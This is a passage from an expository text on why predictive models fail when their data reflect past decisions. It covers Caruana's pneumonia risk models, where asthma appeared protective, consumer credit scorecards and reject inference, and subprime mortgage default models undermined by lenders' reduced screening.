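Caruana pointed out that the same prediction could be right for another purpose. An insurer that wants to know how many patients will survive under existing care should use the lower risk of death predicted for patients with asthma. The pattern is misleading only for someone who plans to change that care.

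### Why the team rejected the network

Caruana and colleagues listed three ways the team could have repaired the asthma fault in the neural network: refitting it without the patients who had asthma, deleting the asthma feature, or marking every patient with asthma as having died. The last would make asthma look dangerous, but only by treating intensive care as equivalent to death.

The team knew about this fault only because a different program had printed it as a rule, and the network might contain other faults like it. Caruana and colleagues gave pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network could score pregnancy as protective and recommend sending these women home. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had similarly described networks as hard to inspect and hard to correct with medical knowledge missing from the data.

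According to Caruana, the team therefore decided to continue only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

### The 2015 reanalysis

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, with the same division into training and test sets. They used an *intelligible model*, one whose separate parts a person can read, question and change. Its formula is

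g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the contributions add up. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and in which every curve is a straight line.

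A risk of 10% is about −2.2 in log odds. The age curve contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 for a patient of 86. Starting from a 10% risk, with every other contribution at zero, the predicted risk would be about 8% for a 40-year-old and 14% for an 86-year-old. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log odds, enough to raise a 10% risk to about 23%.

The fitting procedure built the single-feature curves first, then added 10 of the 1,035 possible feature pairs to explain some of the remaining error, giving the model 56 parts. Each part averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not shift the overall level of predicted risk.

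This model had an AUC of 0.857, the highest in the comparison. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but they show that the researchers had not given up accuracy to get a model they could read.

Asthma again made a negative contribution to the predicted risk. The researchers could remove this contribution or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspected that these patients, too, may get earlier and more aggressive care, but they called for further investigation before anyone edited the model. In his 2017 account of these new patterns, Caruana named heart disease instead of chronic lung disease.

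The curve for heart rate was high for very slow and very fast hearts, as expected, but it also showed a different problem in the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, because the database used zero for anything normal or unmeasured. Caruana and colleagues described this as a surprising discovery, although the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, had explained the coding in a note to its list of features.

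The same coding affected blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Patients with a zero had a lower predicted risk, and the researchers inferred that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If so, the model was partly using the doctors' first impressions, and the link would weaken if a hospital began to test everyone. But a zero could also mean a normal result, and no one can tell from the data which explanation is right. A related problem would arise if a hospital entered a real heart rate of 72, because the model's training data had no patients with a value near it.

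### The limits of editing

Deleting the asthma feature and refitting the model would not reliably remove the fault, because other features can carry the same information. In this dataset, one of the 46 features counted how many of ten listed diseases a patient had. Asthma was one of the ten, so subtracting the other nine from the count shows exactly who had it.

A logistic regression could do this through its weights. Suppose the weight on asthma was −0.5. If the asthma feature were removed, subtracting 0.5 from the weight on the disease count and adding 0.5 to the weight on each of the other nine diseases would keep every prediction the same, though the model would no longer have a term for asthma.

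Caruana's advice was to keep a suspect feature in the data while fitting, then edit its part of the finished model. This helps because the fitting procedure can assign the effect to that feature's own term. But when features overlap, the procedure can divide an effect among them in many ways. Some of the apparent protection could end up in the curve for the disease count, or for wheezing, and would remain after someone removed the asthma term. Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing features could change the curves for the others.

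An editor also needs knowledge from outside the data. In the invented example, removing the asthma term would give every patient the average risk of 10.5%, which is still far too low for patients with asthma under ordinary care. To reach 20%, the editor would have to set their contribution about 0.7 higher than that of other patients. The editor couldn't get that number from the hospital's records, because every patient with asthma had received intensive care. Nor could the editor confirm the change with a held-out test, which would show a worse score.

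People also have to notice that something needs editing. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. If intensive care had reduced the death rate of patients with asthma only from 20% to 12%, the model would have rated asthma as slightly more dangerous than average. Doctors would probably have accepted that, although it greatly understated the danger. The rule program had not revealed the chest pain problem, even though people could read its rules. Its rule sets were also long, averaging 204 rules each in the 1997 study.

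Caruana and colleagues did not confirm that the neural network treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. They wrote that if the rule-based program had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This inference is probably right, since the network had asthma as an input and logistic regression also found the pattern. The team could have tested it without understanding the network's weights, by switching the asthma entry from yes to no for the same patients and checking whether the predicted risk rose. But that test would have worked only for features they already suspected, which was why they wanted a model they could read.

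### The project papers and the later accounts

The asthma story comes mainly from what Caruana wrote two decades later. The 2015 paper cites Ambrosino and colleagues for the rule-based method, but neither their paper nor the 1997 comparison prints the asthma rule. The pattern is well supported, because the 2015 model learned it again from the same records. There is weaker evidence for how the team discovered it and why they rejected the network.

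The explanation is also firmer in the 2015 paper than in Caruana's 2017 account. In the paper, patients with asthma "usually" went directly to intensive care, whereas in the 2017 account the doctors said only that this had possibly happened. The 46 features include no treatments, so the models could not be used to check the explanation.

Selection may also have contributed. If doctors worried about asthma, they would have admitted asthma patients with mild pneumonia while sending home other people who were equally ill. The asthma patients in the records would then have been less ill on average, and would have died less often even without better treatment. Under either explanation, it is unsafe to send asthma patients home based on the model.

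The project's papers were more cautious about the data than the later story might suggest. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model for choosing home treatment should ideally use records of patients treated both in hospital and at home, and they planned to test their model on such data. The asthma rule illustrates the risk of an assumption that Cooper and colleagues had stated in 1997.

The 2005 study is harder to reconcile with the story that a neural network was rejected. It did include patients treated at home, and presented a neural network as the best model. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice would have cut admissions among the 686 test patients from 406 to 292 and, across the country, saved about $1.5 billion a year. They called for more testing first, but did not cite the network's opacity as a reason not to use it. Of the 394 patients the network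 would have sent home, 132 had been treated in hospital, so nobody knew how they would have done at home.

Asthma appeared in neither the rules nor the logistic regression of that study, perhaps partly because of the choice of outcome. A patient who went into intensive care with respiratory failure and survived still counted as having had a dire outcome, so successful treatment was less able to hide the danger.

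Caruana has since argued that the problem is general. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are statistically true but wrong for the model's intended use. He gave no count to support this, and it is best read as a judgement based on inspecting many such models. He also described a problem that no adjustment of the data could fix. If a hospital gives daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records contain no untreated patients, so a model cannot estimate how these patients would fare without the drug.

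Researchers can get that information only by changing care, and the 1997 paper proposed a safer way to do so than sending patients home at random. Researchers would show a model's predictions to some doctors, chosen at random, but every doctor would still make the final decision. They would then compare the two groups of doctors by how many patients went home and how patients fared. The 2005 paper cites a similar trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced hospital resource use without harming patients' well-being.

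## Consumer credit scorecards: prediction without explanation

The pneumonia researchers could not know how their hospital patients would have done at home. Lenders similarly never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. For decades they have used past loans to choose new borrowers, mostly with a *scorecard*, a table that gives points for each answer on an application. The people who built scorecards seldom tried to explain why an answer was correlated with repayment, and some argued publicly that they didn't need to.

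### Durand's good and bad loans

David Durand of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private US institute, carried out the first statistical study of the question. He collected samples of good and bad instalment loans from banks and finance companies and compared the borrowers. Durand (1941), in *Summary of Findings*, reports that good borrowers had usually spent longer in their jobs and more often had bank accounts. Women were better risks than men. This surprised several credit executives, who suspected that other factors explained the difference.

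Durand ranked features by an *efficiency index*, which can be calculated from the tables in another chapter of his study, *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (1941). The index is the sum of the percentage-point differences between the samples of good and bad loans in every category where bad loans have the larger share. For new cars, buyers earning under $250 a month accounted for 72.0% of the repossessed cars and 54.4% of the others, so income had an index of 17.6. The down payment, as a percentage of the price, had an index of 46.

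Durand was careful about interpreting links between loan terms and credit risk. Long contracts went with more repossessions for new cars, but apparently not for used ones. Durand thought this was because lenders gave long contracts only on expensive used cars, whose buyers were better risks, and this offset the effect of contract length. He also noted that people who ask for a short contract probably dislike debt, so a lender who forces a short contract on someone who wants a long one should not expect much improvement. Borrowers with three or more guarantors were poor risks, apparently because lenders demanded more security from people they already doubted.

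Durand combined several features into formulas, but thought these would interest students of statistics more than credit executives.

### From past accounts to points

The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a credit-scoring company in 1956. Two years later they wrote to the 50 largest US lenders, and only one replied, according to Rona-Tas's *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*. Large shops took up scoring in the 1960s and banks followed from the mid-1970s, but mortgage lenders mostly waited until the 1990s. Reichert, Cho and Wagner report in *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* that by about 1980 Sears had roughly 1,800 models, one for each of two charge cards at each of its 900 or so stores.

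Kelly (1998), in *Tackling change and uncertainty in credit scoring*, describes how builders usually make a scorecard. They label old accounts good or bad, with "bad" often meaning some number of months in arrears. They divide each feature into bands, fit a model, typically by linear or logistic regression, and test it on held-out data. Finally, they rescale the weights and round them to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up.

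Here is a small scorecard with invented points.

| Feature | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time in present job | Under 2 years | 0 |
| | 2 to 5 years | 10 |
| | Over 5 years | 25 |
| Bank accounts | None | 0 |
| | Checking only | 15 |
| | Checking and savings | 30 |
| Home | Rents | 0 |
| | Owns | 20 |

Suppose a total of 60 means ten good loans for every bad one, and each further 20 points doubles those odds:

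score = 60 + 20 × log₂(odds / 10)

The builder converts a weight from a logistic regression that predicts good loans into points by multiplying it by 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9. The 20 points for owning a home therefore correspond to a weight of about 0.69.

If the lender earns $100 on a good loan and loses $1,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at odds of ten good loans to one bad, so it sets the cutoff at 60. A tenant with six years in the same job and both kinds of account scores 55, with odds of about 8.4 to one, and the lender refuses the loan. A homeowner with the same other answers scores 75, with odds of about 17 to one, and gets the loan. In practice, lenders often referred applicants close to the cutoff to staff.

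Lenders had to wait to see which accounts went bad, so scorecards relied on old data. Thomas notes in *Consumer Credit Modelling* that builders usually used data on people who had applied more than two years earlier, and assumed that creditworthiness did not depend on time.

Default was also only a proxy for profit, which was the lenders' goal. A cardholder who clears the balance every month never defaults but may earn the bank little, while one who pays late may bring in fees.

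### Whether a feature needs a reason

Thomas describes the philosophy of credit scoring as pragmatic. Scorecard builders considered any information that improved the prediction and did not attempt a causal model. According to Rona-Tas, Fair argued before Congress in 1979 that lenders should be free to use any feature, including race, sex and religion, because better predictions would make loans more affordable.

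Noel Capon, a professor of marketing, was the best-known critic. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), he argued that a points system could be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In 1982 he called the method "brute force empiricism" because its builders looked for whatever correlated with repayment and had no theory of why people default. In practice, an applicant who loses points for a feature with no obvious bearing on money doesn't know what to do differently, and a lender who doesn't know why the feature predicts repayment can't tell when it will stop doing so.

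One reply was that leaving out a predictive feature is also unfair. Suppose 4% of women and 8% of men default, equal numbers of each apply, and nothing else on the form distinguishes them. A lender barred from considering sex will estimate everyone's risk at 6%, which is too high for every woman. Kelly cites the statisticians David Hand and William Henley for the general point.

Another reply was that an explanation for a correlation can often be found later. In the mid-1990s the Bank of New York refused a Toys "R" Us credit card to Lawrence Lindsey, a governor of the Federal Reserve, partly because other lenders had made many recent inquiries about his credit. The general counsel of Fair, Isaac defended the practice in American Banker, though he conceded that Lindsey would probably have paid. The company had found that applicants with seven or eight inquiries were three times as risky as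 the average applicant and six times as risky as those with none. He added that such people may be taking on too much debt. This explanation is plausible, but the company would have had the same statistical grounds for counting inquiries if it were false.

The weights are poor evidence about reasons because a wide range of them gives almost the same accuracy, which Kelly describes as a "flat maximum". The choice of weights can still matter a great deal for an individual applicant. When Rona-Tas applied three common methods to British data, whether the prediction was right depended on the method in 38% of cases.

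US law settled the dispute mostly in favour of the builders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, extended in 1976, prohibited discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, sex and marital status. Age was a partial exception. A lender could include it in a scorecard that was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as applicants aged 62 or over did not lose points for it. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), gives four conditions for such a system:

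1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose is to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. Its builders used accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary.

The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no timetable for revalidating a scorecard, but suggests checking delinquency rates by score or comparing recent applicants with the original ones. Lenders often make that comparison with a measure called the population stability index. Neither check shows why a feature predicts repayment. The commentary also requires lenders to give applicants the actual reasons for a refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicants.

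Until 2026, the commentary also warned that people could challenge a neutral scoring feature if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, which gave lenders some reason to have a justification ready. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended that reading of the Act, effective that July.

A scorecard builder who doesn't explain why a feature predicts repayment can't be wrong about the explanation. But anyone who uses the scorecard still relies on the assumptions that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted applicants who gave the same answers, and that the relationships between answers and repayment in old accounts will continue to hold.

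### The applicants nobody lent to

Durand doubted the first of these. Lenders had already removed the worst risks from his samples, so he warned that his formulas would be useful only for a second round of selection after the lender's usual one.

Durand's most surprising result was that income had almost no relation to risk in most samples of cash loans. He thought this might be partly because lenders insisted on a job and a minimum income, so the samples contained no paupers. He stressed that the result was no reason to start lending to paupers. Figures from one large company, covering some two million loans, fit his explanation. Borrowers earning $50 a month or less received 0.7% of the loans but accounted for 1.6% of those the company wrote off.

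Selection can also hide a risk completely. Suppose 1,000 of a lender's 5,000 applicants have recently changed jobs. Loan officers interview these applicants and approve only the 200 who seem strongest, but don't record their reasons. The lender then builds a scorecard from its files.

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among those approved | Defaults if everyone got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
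| Changed jobs recently | 1,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 210 (21%) |
| Did not | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 200 (5%) |

In the lender's files on approved borrowers, people who recently changed jobs default as often as everyone else, so the scorecard gives a job change no points either way. A held-out test on other approved borrowers finds the same. If the lender replaces the interviews with the scorecard and approves all 1,000 job changers, it will expect 50 defaults and get 210.

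*Reject inference* is the attempt to fill in the missing outcomes. Kelly reports that one common method counts previously rejected applicants as bad. Here that would give job changers a default rate of 81%, almost four times the true figure. Another method is to assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants who gave the same answers. That gives 5% and repeats the original mistake. The true rate lies between the two, but it can't be determined from the files.

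US rules added to the difficulty because, as Reichert and colleagues described them, they required the data to represent all applicants, including those the lender had rejected. The researchers favoured models with separate groups for good loans, bad loans and refusals. This includes rejected applicants in the data, but the model can learn from them only whom the lender used to reject.

The direct remedy is to lend to some of the people the lender would normally refuse. If the lender in the example chose 100 of the 800 refused job changers at random, about 25 would default. At the earlier figures of $100 and $1,000, this would cost about $17,500, and the sample would be large enough to distinguish a default rate of 25% from one of 5%. Rona-Tas objects that different people apply when they know a lender has stopped screening. That is a good argument against announcing that screening has stopped,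 but a weaker one against lending to a small random sample that applicants don't know about.

### When the same answer comes to mean something else

The second belief, that the links will last, is easier to check. Kelly examined 92,258 personal loans that a UK bank granted between 1993 and 1997. The share of borrowers with a cheque guarantee card fell substantially, while more people borrowed to consolidate other debts. Borrowers repaying by direct debit rose from about 94% to over 99% at the start of 1995. Kelly suggested that the bank had begun to favour direct debit or even require it. If so, choosing direct debit might once have reflected how a borrower managed money, but afterwards it showed only that they had accepted the bank's terms.

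Statisticians call such changes *population drift*, and they need not make a scorecard worse. If people with the same answers continue to default at the same rate, its predictions remain right even when the mix of people changes. Kelly built four scorecards, one from each year's loans from 1993 to 1996, and tested them on later months using the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC, minus 1. The results ranged from 0.30 to 0.59, a wide range given that lenders might replace a scorecard to gain 0.02. But the four scorecards' results rose and fell together, and the newer scorecards did not consistently beat the older ones. These monthly results do not clearly support Kelly's claim, in the introduction, that drift is to blame for declining performance.

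In *Temporally adaptive classification in consumer banking applications*, Adams, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2009) compared scorecards on UK bank loans from 1993 to 1998, which Kelly, Hand and Niall Adams had studied in a 1999 paper on changing populations. Scorecards that updated continuously did only slightly better than one fixed after the first year. Even that gain may be overstated, because lenders learn a loan's outcome long after the application, a problem the 2009 team left for later work. The UK evidence clearly shows that borrowers changed, but the damage to predictions was small or hard to detect.

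People can also change what a feature means on purpose. An *authorized user* can use a cardholder's account without being responsible for the debt. US credit reports often include the account's history under the authorized user's name, so a parent's long record of prompt payment could raise a child's score. Around 2007, websites were paying cardholders with good records to add strangers, who paid for the listing and generally never used the card. Unlike a spouse's or child's listing, which reflected a real financial relationship, a buyer's listing showed only that they had paid a fee.

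Fair Isaac, whose FICO scores were the most widely used in the United States, announced in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorized-user accounts. This would have made it useless to buy a listing on a stranger's account, but it would also have discarded genuine histories, including those of married people who relied on a spouse's account. In 2008 the company reversed this decision and said the new score would count these accounts but limit the benefit of bought listings. It kept the method secret, so outsiders could not check how well the method distinguished strangers from relatives.

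The pandemic changed what a clean credit record meant, without any deception by borrowers. From March 2020, US law generally required lenders that granted payment relief to keep reporting borrowers as current if they had been current before the relief. The government also paused payments on federal student loans and reported even overdue ones as current. During the pause, a student loan in good standing no longer showed that the borrower had been making payments.

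Average scores rose. Some of the increase was probably real, since many households used government payments to reduce their card debts. But overdue student loans that suddenly became current also raised scores, without any change in the borrower's ability to pay. Payments resumed in late 2023, and missed payments began to reappear on credit reports in early 2025. That year, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that many newly delinquent borrowers had lost more than 100 points.

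That is good evidence that the pause had hidden a risk of missed student loan payments, but weaker evidence that scores had understated the risk on other debts, because a newly reported missed payment automatically lowers a score. A better test would compare people scored before the relief with people who had the same scores during it, and see whether the second group defaulted more often on new car loans or credit cards.

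### Scorecards and loan officers

Defenders of scoring said it should be compared with the loan officers it replaced. Fair, Isaac's general counsel claimed that switching from human judgment to scoring typically cut delinquencies by 20% to 30% at the same acceptance rate. His company sold scorecards, and he did not cite the studies behind the figure. He also argued that a lender only needs to be right about the level of risk in each group, not about each person.

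Research on prediction in general supports the defenders. Rona-Tas describes a review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with statistical methods. Statistical methods did better in up to half of the studies, people did better in at most one in seven, and the rest showed little difference. Only five of the studies concerned economic matters. Statistical methods did better in four of those, two of them by more than a small margin.

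Direct evidence from lending was thinner. In 1979 two supporters of scoring, Gary Chandler and John Coffman, acknowledged that nobody had reported a study comparing how well scorecards and loan officers predicted creditworthiness. Researchers had only studied cases in which loan officers overruled a scorecard and approved applicants who scored below the cutoff. These loans tended to turn out badly. But Rona-Tas points out that researchers had compared them with the average loan, when the fair comparison was with loans to applicants who had only just passed the cutoff. The studies also left out applicants who passed the cutoff but were turned away by the officer, and nobody knows how they would have repaid.

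## Subprime mortgage models and the information lenders stopped collecting

Loan officers could make statistical models look better than they were. In the late 1990s, models that predicted default on US subprime mortgages worked partly because lenders had already turned away some risky applicants for reasons missing from the models' data. When lenders stopped checking for those reasons, borrowers with a given credit score were riskier than before.

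### Hard and soft information

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a weak credit history, often because of a recent missed payment or bankruptcy. In *securitization*, a lender sells its loans to a buyer who pools them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The investors bear most of the loss if borrowers default. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

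Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this changed what lenders wanted to know. *Hard information* is anything an outsider can verify, such as a credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). *Soft information* is what a lender cannot easily document or prove to others. For example, a loan officer may learn in an interview that an applicant is likely to lose their job, or suspect that an appraiser has overvalued the house.

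The three economists set out the lender's incentives in a mathematical model, which works as follows.

1. The lender sees the hard information for free. If it is clearly good or clearly bad, paying staff to find out more is not worthwhile.
2. For borrowers in between, a lender that keeps its loans pays for soft information. It refuses the worst applicants and offers the safest a lower interest rate.
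3. A lender that sells its loans gets a price based only on the hard information and the interest rate. It could therefore sell a loan it knows to be bad for the same price as a good one.
4. Investors realise this and pay less for all such loans. The lender no longer gains from soft information, so it stops collecting it.

In a formal model of lending, careful screening can last only while the share of loans sold stays below a certain level. Above another level, lenders can rely on hard information alone.

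The effect on a default model is the same as in the earlier example of applicants who had recently changed jobs, where interviews kept the default rate at 5% instead of 21%. A model fitted to those loans will still predict 5% after the interviews stop, because its inputs haven't changed.

### Testing an old model on new loans

Rajan and colleagues studied about 2.9 million subprime loans for first-time home purchases from 1997 to 2006. Their database covered over 90% of securitized subprime loans but no loans that lenders had kept. It also lacked soft information, so the researchers had to look for indirect signs that lenders had stopped using it.

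Interest rates were one sign that lenders were relying less on soft information. A lender that uses soft information often charges different rates to two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio. Those two features explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, especially for scores below 600, where soft information should matter most.

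The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment to predict whether a borrower would default within 24 months. Each input had one weight for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets, and another for those who had not. The researchers kept these weights fixed and applied the model to loans from 2001 to 2006, when the securitized share averaged about 70%.

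| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

By 2006 the model failed to predict more than three quarters of defaults. Its errors were also larger for the borrowers for whom soft information should matter most. Among 2006 loans, the error was about 8 percentage points larger when the borrower's credit score was 70 points lower, and about 2 percentage points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher.

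The model might have become less accurate over time even if lenders had not changed their practices. To check this, the researchers fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and applied it to similar loans from 1999. They then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults on loans from 2000. The error was about one percentage point each time, too small to distinguish from zero. Testing on later loans is stricter than an ordinary held-out test, but someone who tested a model this way in this period would have found nothing wrong.

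They also compared loans by documentation. Soft information adds less when borrowers have proved their income and assets, so the model should be more accurate on those loans. For this comparison, they refitted the model each year to all earlier loans. For 2003 loans, the error was 3.2 points with low documentation and 2.2 with full documentation. For 2006 loans, it was 20.1 and 9.8 points. The two kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same postal districts, so a local slump should have affected both.

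This comparison is the study's best evidence, but it assumes that a slump hurts both kinds of borrower equally. Loans from 2001 and 2002 also showed no such gap, although the model underpredicted defaults in both years. The United States had a recession in 2001, which could explain those early errors without any change in screening.

### What the interest rate had contributed

The model's inputs included some soft information indirectly, through the interest rate, because a lender who had doubts about a borrower could charge more. Among fully documented loans from 1997 to 2000, an interest rate one percentage point higher was associated with about 26% higher odds of default, even when the model's other inputs were the same. Once lenders set rates mainly from the score and loan-to-value ratio, the rate added little information to the model's other inputs.

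Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015), in a later version of the paper, report that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. In the 2009 version, the fit of the whole model also declined. On a measure where 100% would be perfect, the model scored 7% on the loans used to build it, about 3% on loans from 2001 and about 1% on loans from 2006.

Using the interest rate as an input also complicates the study. US mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2003. The 2009 default model did not adjust for this, so it would have predicted lower risk for borrowers simply because rates had fallen. With its weights, a two-point fall would lower a predicted risk of 12% to about 8%. Some of the error in the table may therefore come from falling rates rather than from screening. It is harder to explain in this way why fully documented loans had smaller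 errors, because the interest rate had slightly more weight for those loans.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the new policy. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. In Haavelmo's terms, such a relation has little autonomy.

For subprime loans, the change was the growth of a market in which lenders could sell them. The model's users wanted to know the probability of default for a borrower with certain recorded features. The model had actually estimated

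P(default | recorded features, approved by a lender of the late 1990s)

The second condition was not one of the model's inputs, so the model did not change when the condition stopped being true. This is a reason mismatch if users believed the recorded features alone explained why the predictions were accurate.

Rajan and colleagues examined whether the rating agencies had expected the extra defaults. In a securitized pool, the riskier claims absorb losses first, which protects investors who hold the safest claims, rated AAA. If the agencies had expected more defaults, they should have required more of this protection in the pools where the old model's errors were largest. The researchers found at most a weak relationship between the protection and the errors in pools from 2005 and 2006, and concluded that the agencies either did not know that lending had changed or chose to overlook it. In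 November 2007, after the prices of subprime securities had fallen sharply, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

A longer history does not solve the problem, because it mixes loans from lenders who screened with loans from lenders who didn't. When the researchers refitted the model using all loans up to 2005, the error for 2006 fell from 25.5 points to 15.1, which was still large. They also warned about the international Basel II rules, which base a bank's required capital partly on default models. If a regulator relies on a model like this one, lenders can make loans that look safe on the recorded features but are riskier in other ways.

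### Falling house prices

A borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt. When prices fall, the sale may no longer cover the debt. Falling house prices are therefore the main rival explanation for the defaults.

Rajan and colleagues point out that August 2007 was the first month in which a national house price index was lower than it had been two years earlier. National prices had therefore not fallen over the first 24 months of loans made in 2004 or before, yet the model still underpredicted defaults on those loans. The researchers also gave the model each state's actual change in house prices over the two years after a loan was made, which no lender could have known in advance. With yearly refitting, this reduced the error from 8.3 points to 4.9 for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans, but made little difference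 for earlier years.

House prices thus explain about 40% of the 2005 error and 60% of the 2006 error. They may explain some of the rest, because the model's estimate of their effect came from years when prices mostly rose. Those years contain little information about the effect of falling prices, just as Haavelmo's tests on level ground gave little information about slopes. Borrowers with high loan-to-value ratios are also the first to owe more than their homes are worth, so the larger errors on their loans fit both explanations.

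*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2011) concludes that weaker lending standards alone cannot explain the rise in foreclosures. The 2009 version of the paper also examines what analysts wrote before the crisis. On the whole, the analysts understood that a fall in house prices would be disastrous, but thought it unlikely. To that extent, they made a bad forecast about prices rather than misunderstanding why a model works.

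The two causes are also hard to separate because they occurred in the same places. Nadauld and Sherlund (2009) linked more than 6.7 million subprime loans to the securities that contained them. They found that securitization encouraged banks to buy poor-quality loans in areas where house prices were rising fast.

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a broader objection. They used mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. They fitted a model to each year's loans and tested it on loans from each of the other years. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2007 overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 363%, while one fitted to 2015 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by more than 84%.

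Giving the models the actual later path of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment improved their predictions, but not enough. A model fitted to 2009 purchase loans still overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42%. A more flexible machine-learning method that combined the votes of 2,000 decision trees usually did worse. The private securitization that Rajan and colleagues blamed had almost disappeared by the time these loans were made, so Kiefer and Mayock found that explanation unsatisfying.

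Their results show that a default model can fail on new loans for many reasons, so large errors alone are poor evidence that lenders have stopped screening. But the fact that models generally become less accurate over time doesn't explain why the errors for low-documentation and full-documentation loans diverged after 2002.

### The 620 threshold

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of securitization by comparing almost identical borrowers. They argued that mortgage buyers followed a rule of thumb and were much more willing to buy loans to people with credit scores of 620 or above. A borrower who scores 620 is, if anything, slightly safer than one who scores 619. But among securitized loans with low documentation, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below. Keys and colleagues concluded that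 lenders had screened less carefully where they expected to sell the loan easily.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, trace the threshold to a different source. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, sent lenders instructions on how closely to examine applicants. Those scoring above 660 needed only a basic review, while those below 620 needed a particularly detailed one. Its counterpart Fannie Mae issued similar guidelines, and both companies built the thresholds into software that became standard in the industry. An applicant scoring 619 was more likely than one scoring 620 to have their file passed to a person, who might ask for an interview. Neither company refused to buy loans to borrowers scoring below 620.

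A lender that never sold a loan could also have reason to use such a threshold. Bubb and Kaufman show this with a mathematical model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a detailed check costs 2% of the loan and exposes half of the applicants who would default, and the lender loses the whole loan in a default. If 4% of applicants with a certain score would default, the check saves an average of 2% of the loan, which equals its cost. The lender therefore checks applicants below that score and approves those above it without a check. About 2% of approved loans just below the threshold default, compared with 4% just above it.

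Bubb and Kaufman then examined data on both the loans lenders had sold and those they had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders securitized did not. If easier sales had caused the laxer screening, that share should have jumped too.

Keys and colleagues replied that this result came from mixing two markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and another for loans that only private firms would buy. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults without a jump in securitization among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. They objected to studying only loans with low documentation, because the amount of documentation a lender asks for is part of how it screens borrowers.

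In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both securitized and bank-held loans, and again found that securitization had affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) maintained that the thresholds could not be used to measure such an effect. Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on this point, because the guidelines gave lenders a reason to screen more carefully below 620 whether or not they planned to sell the loans. Securitization may still have affected screening elsewhere.

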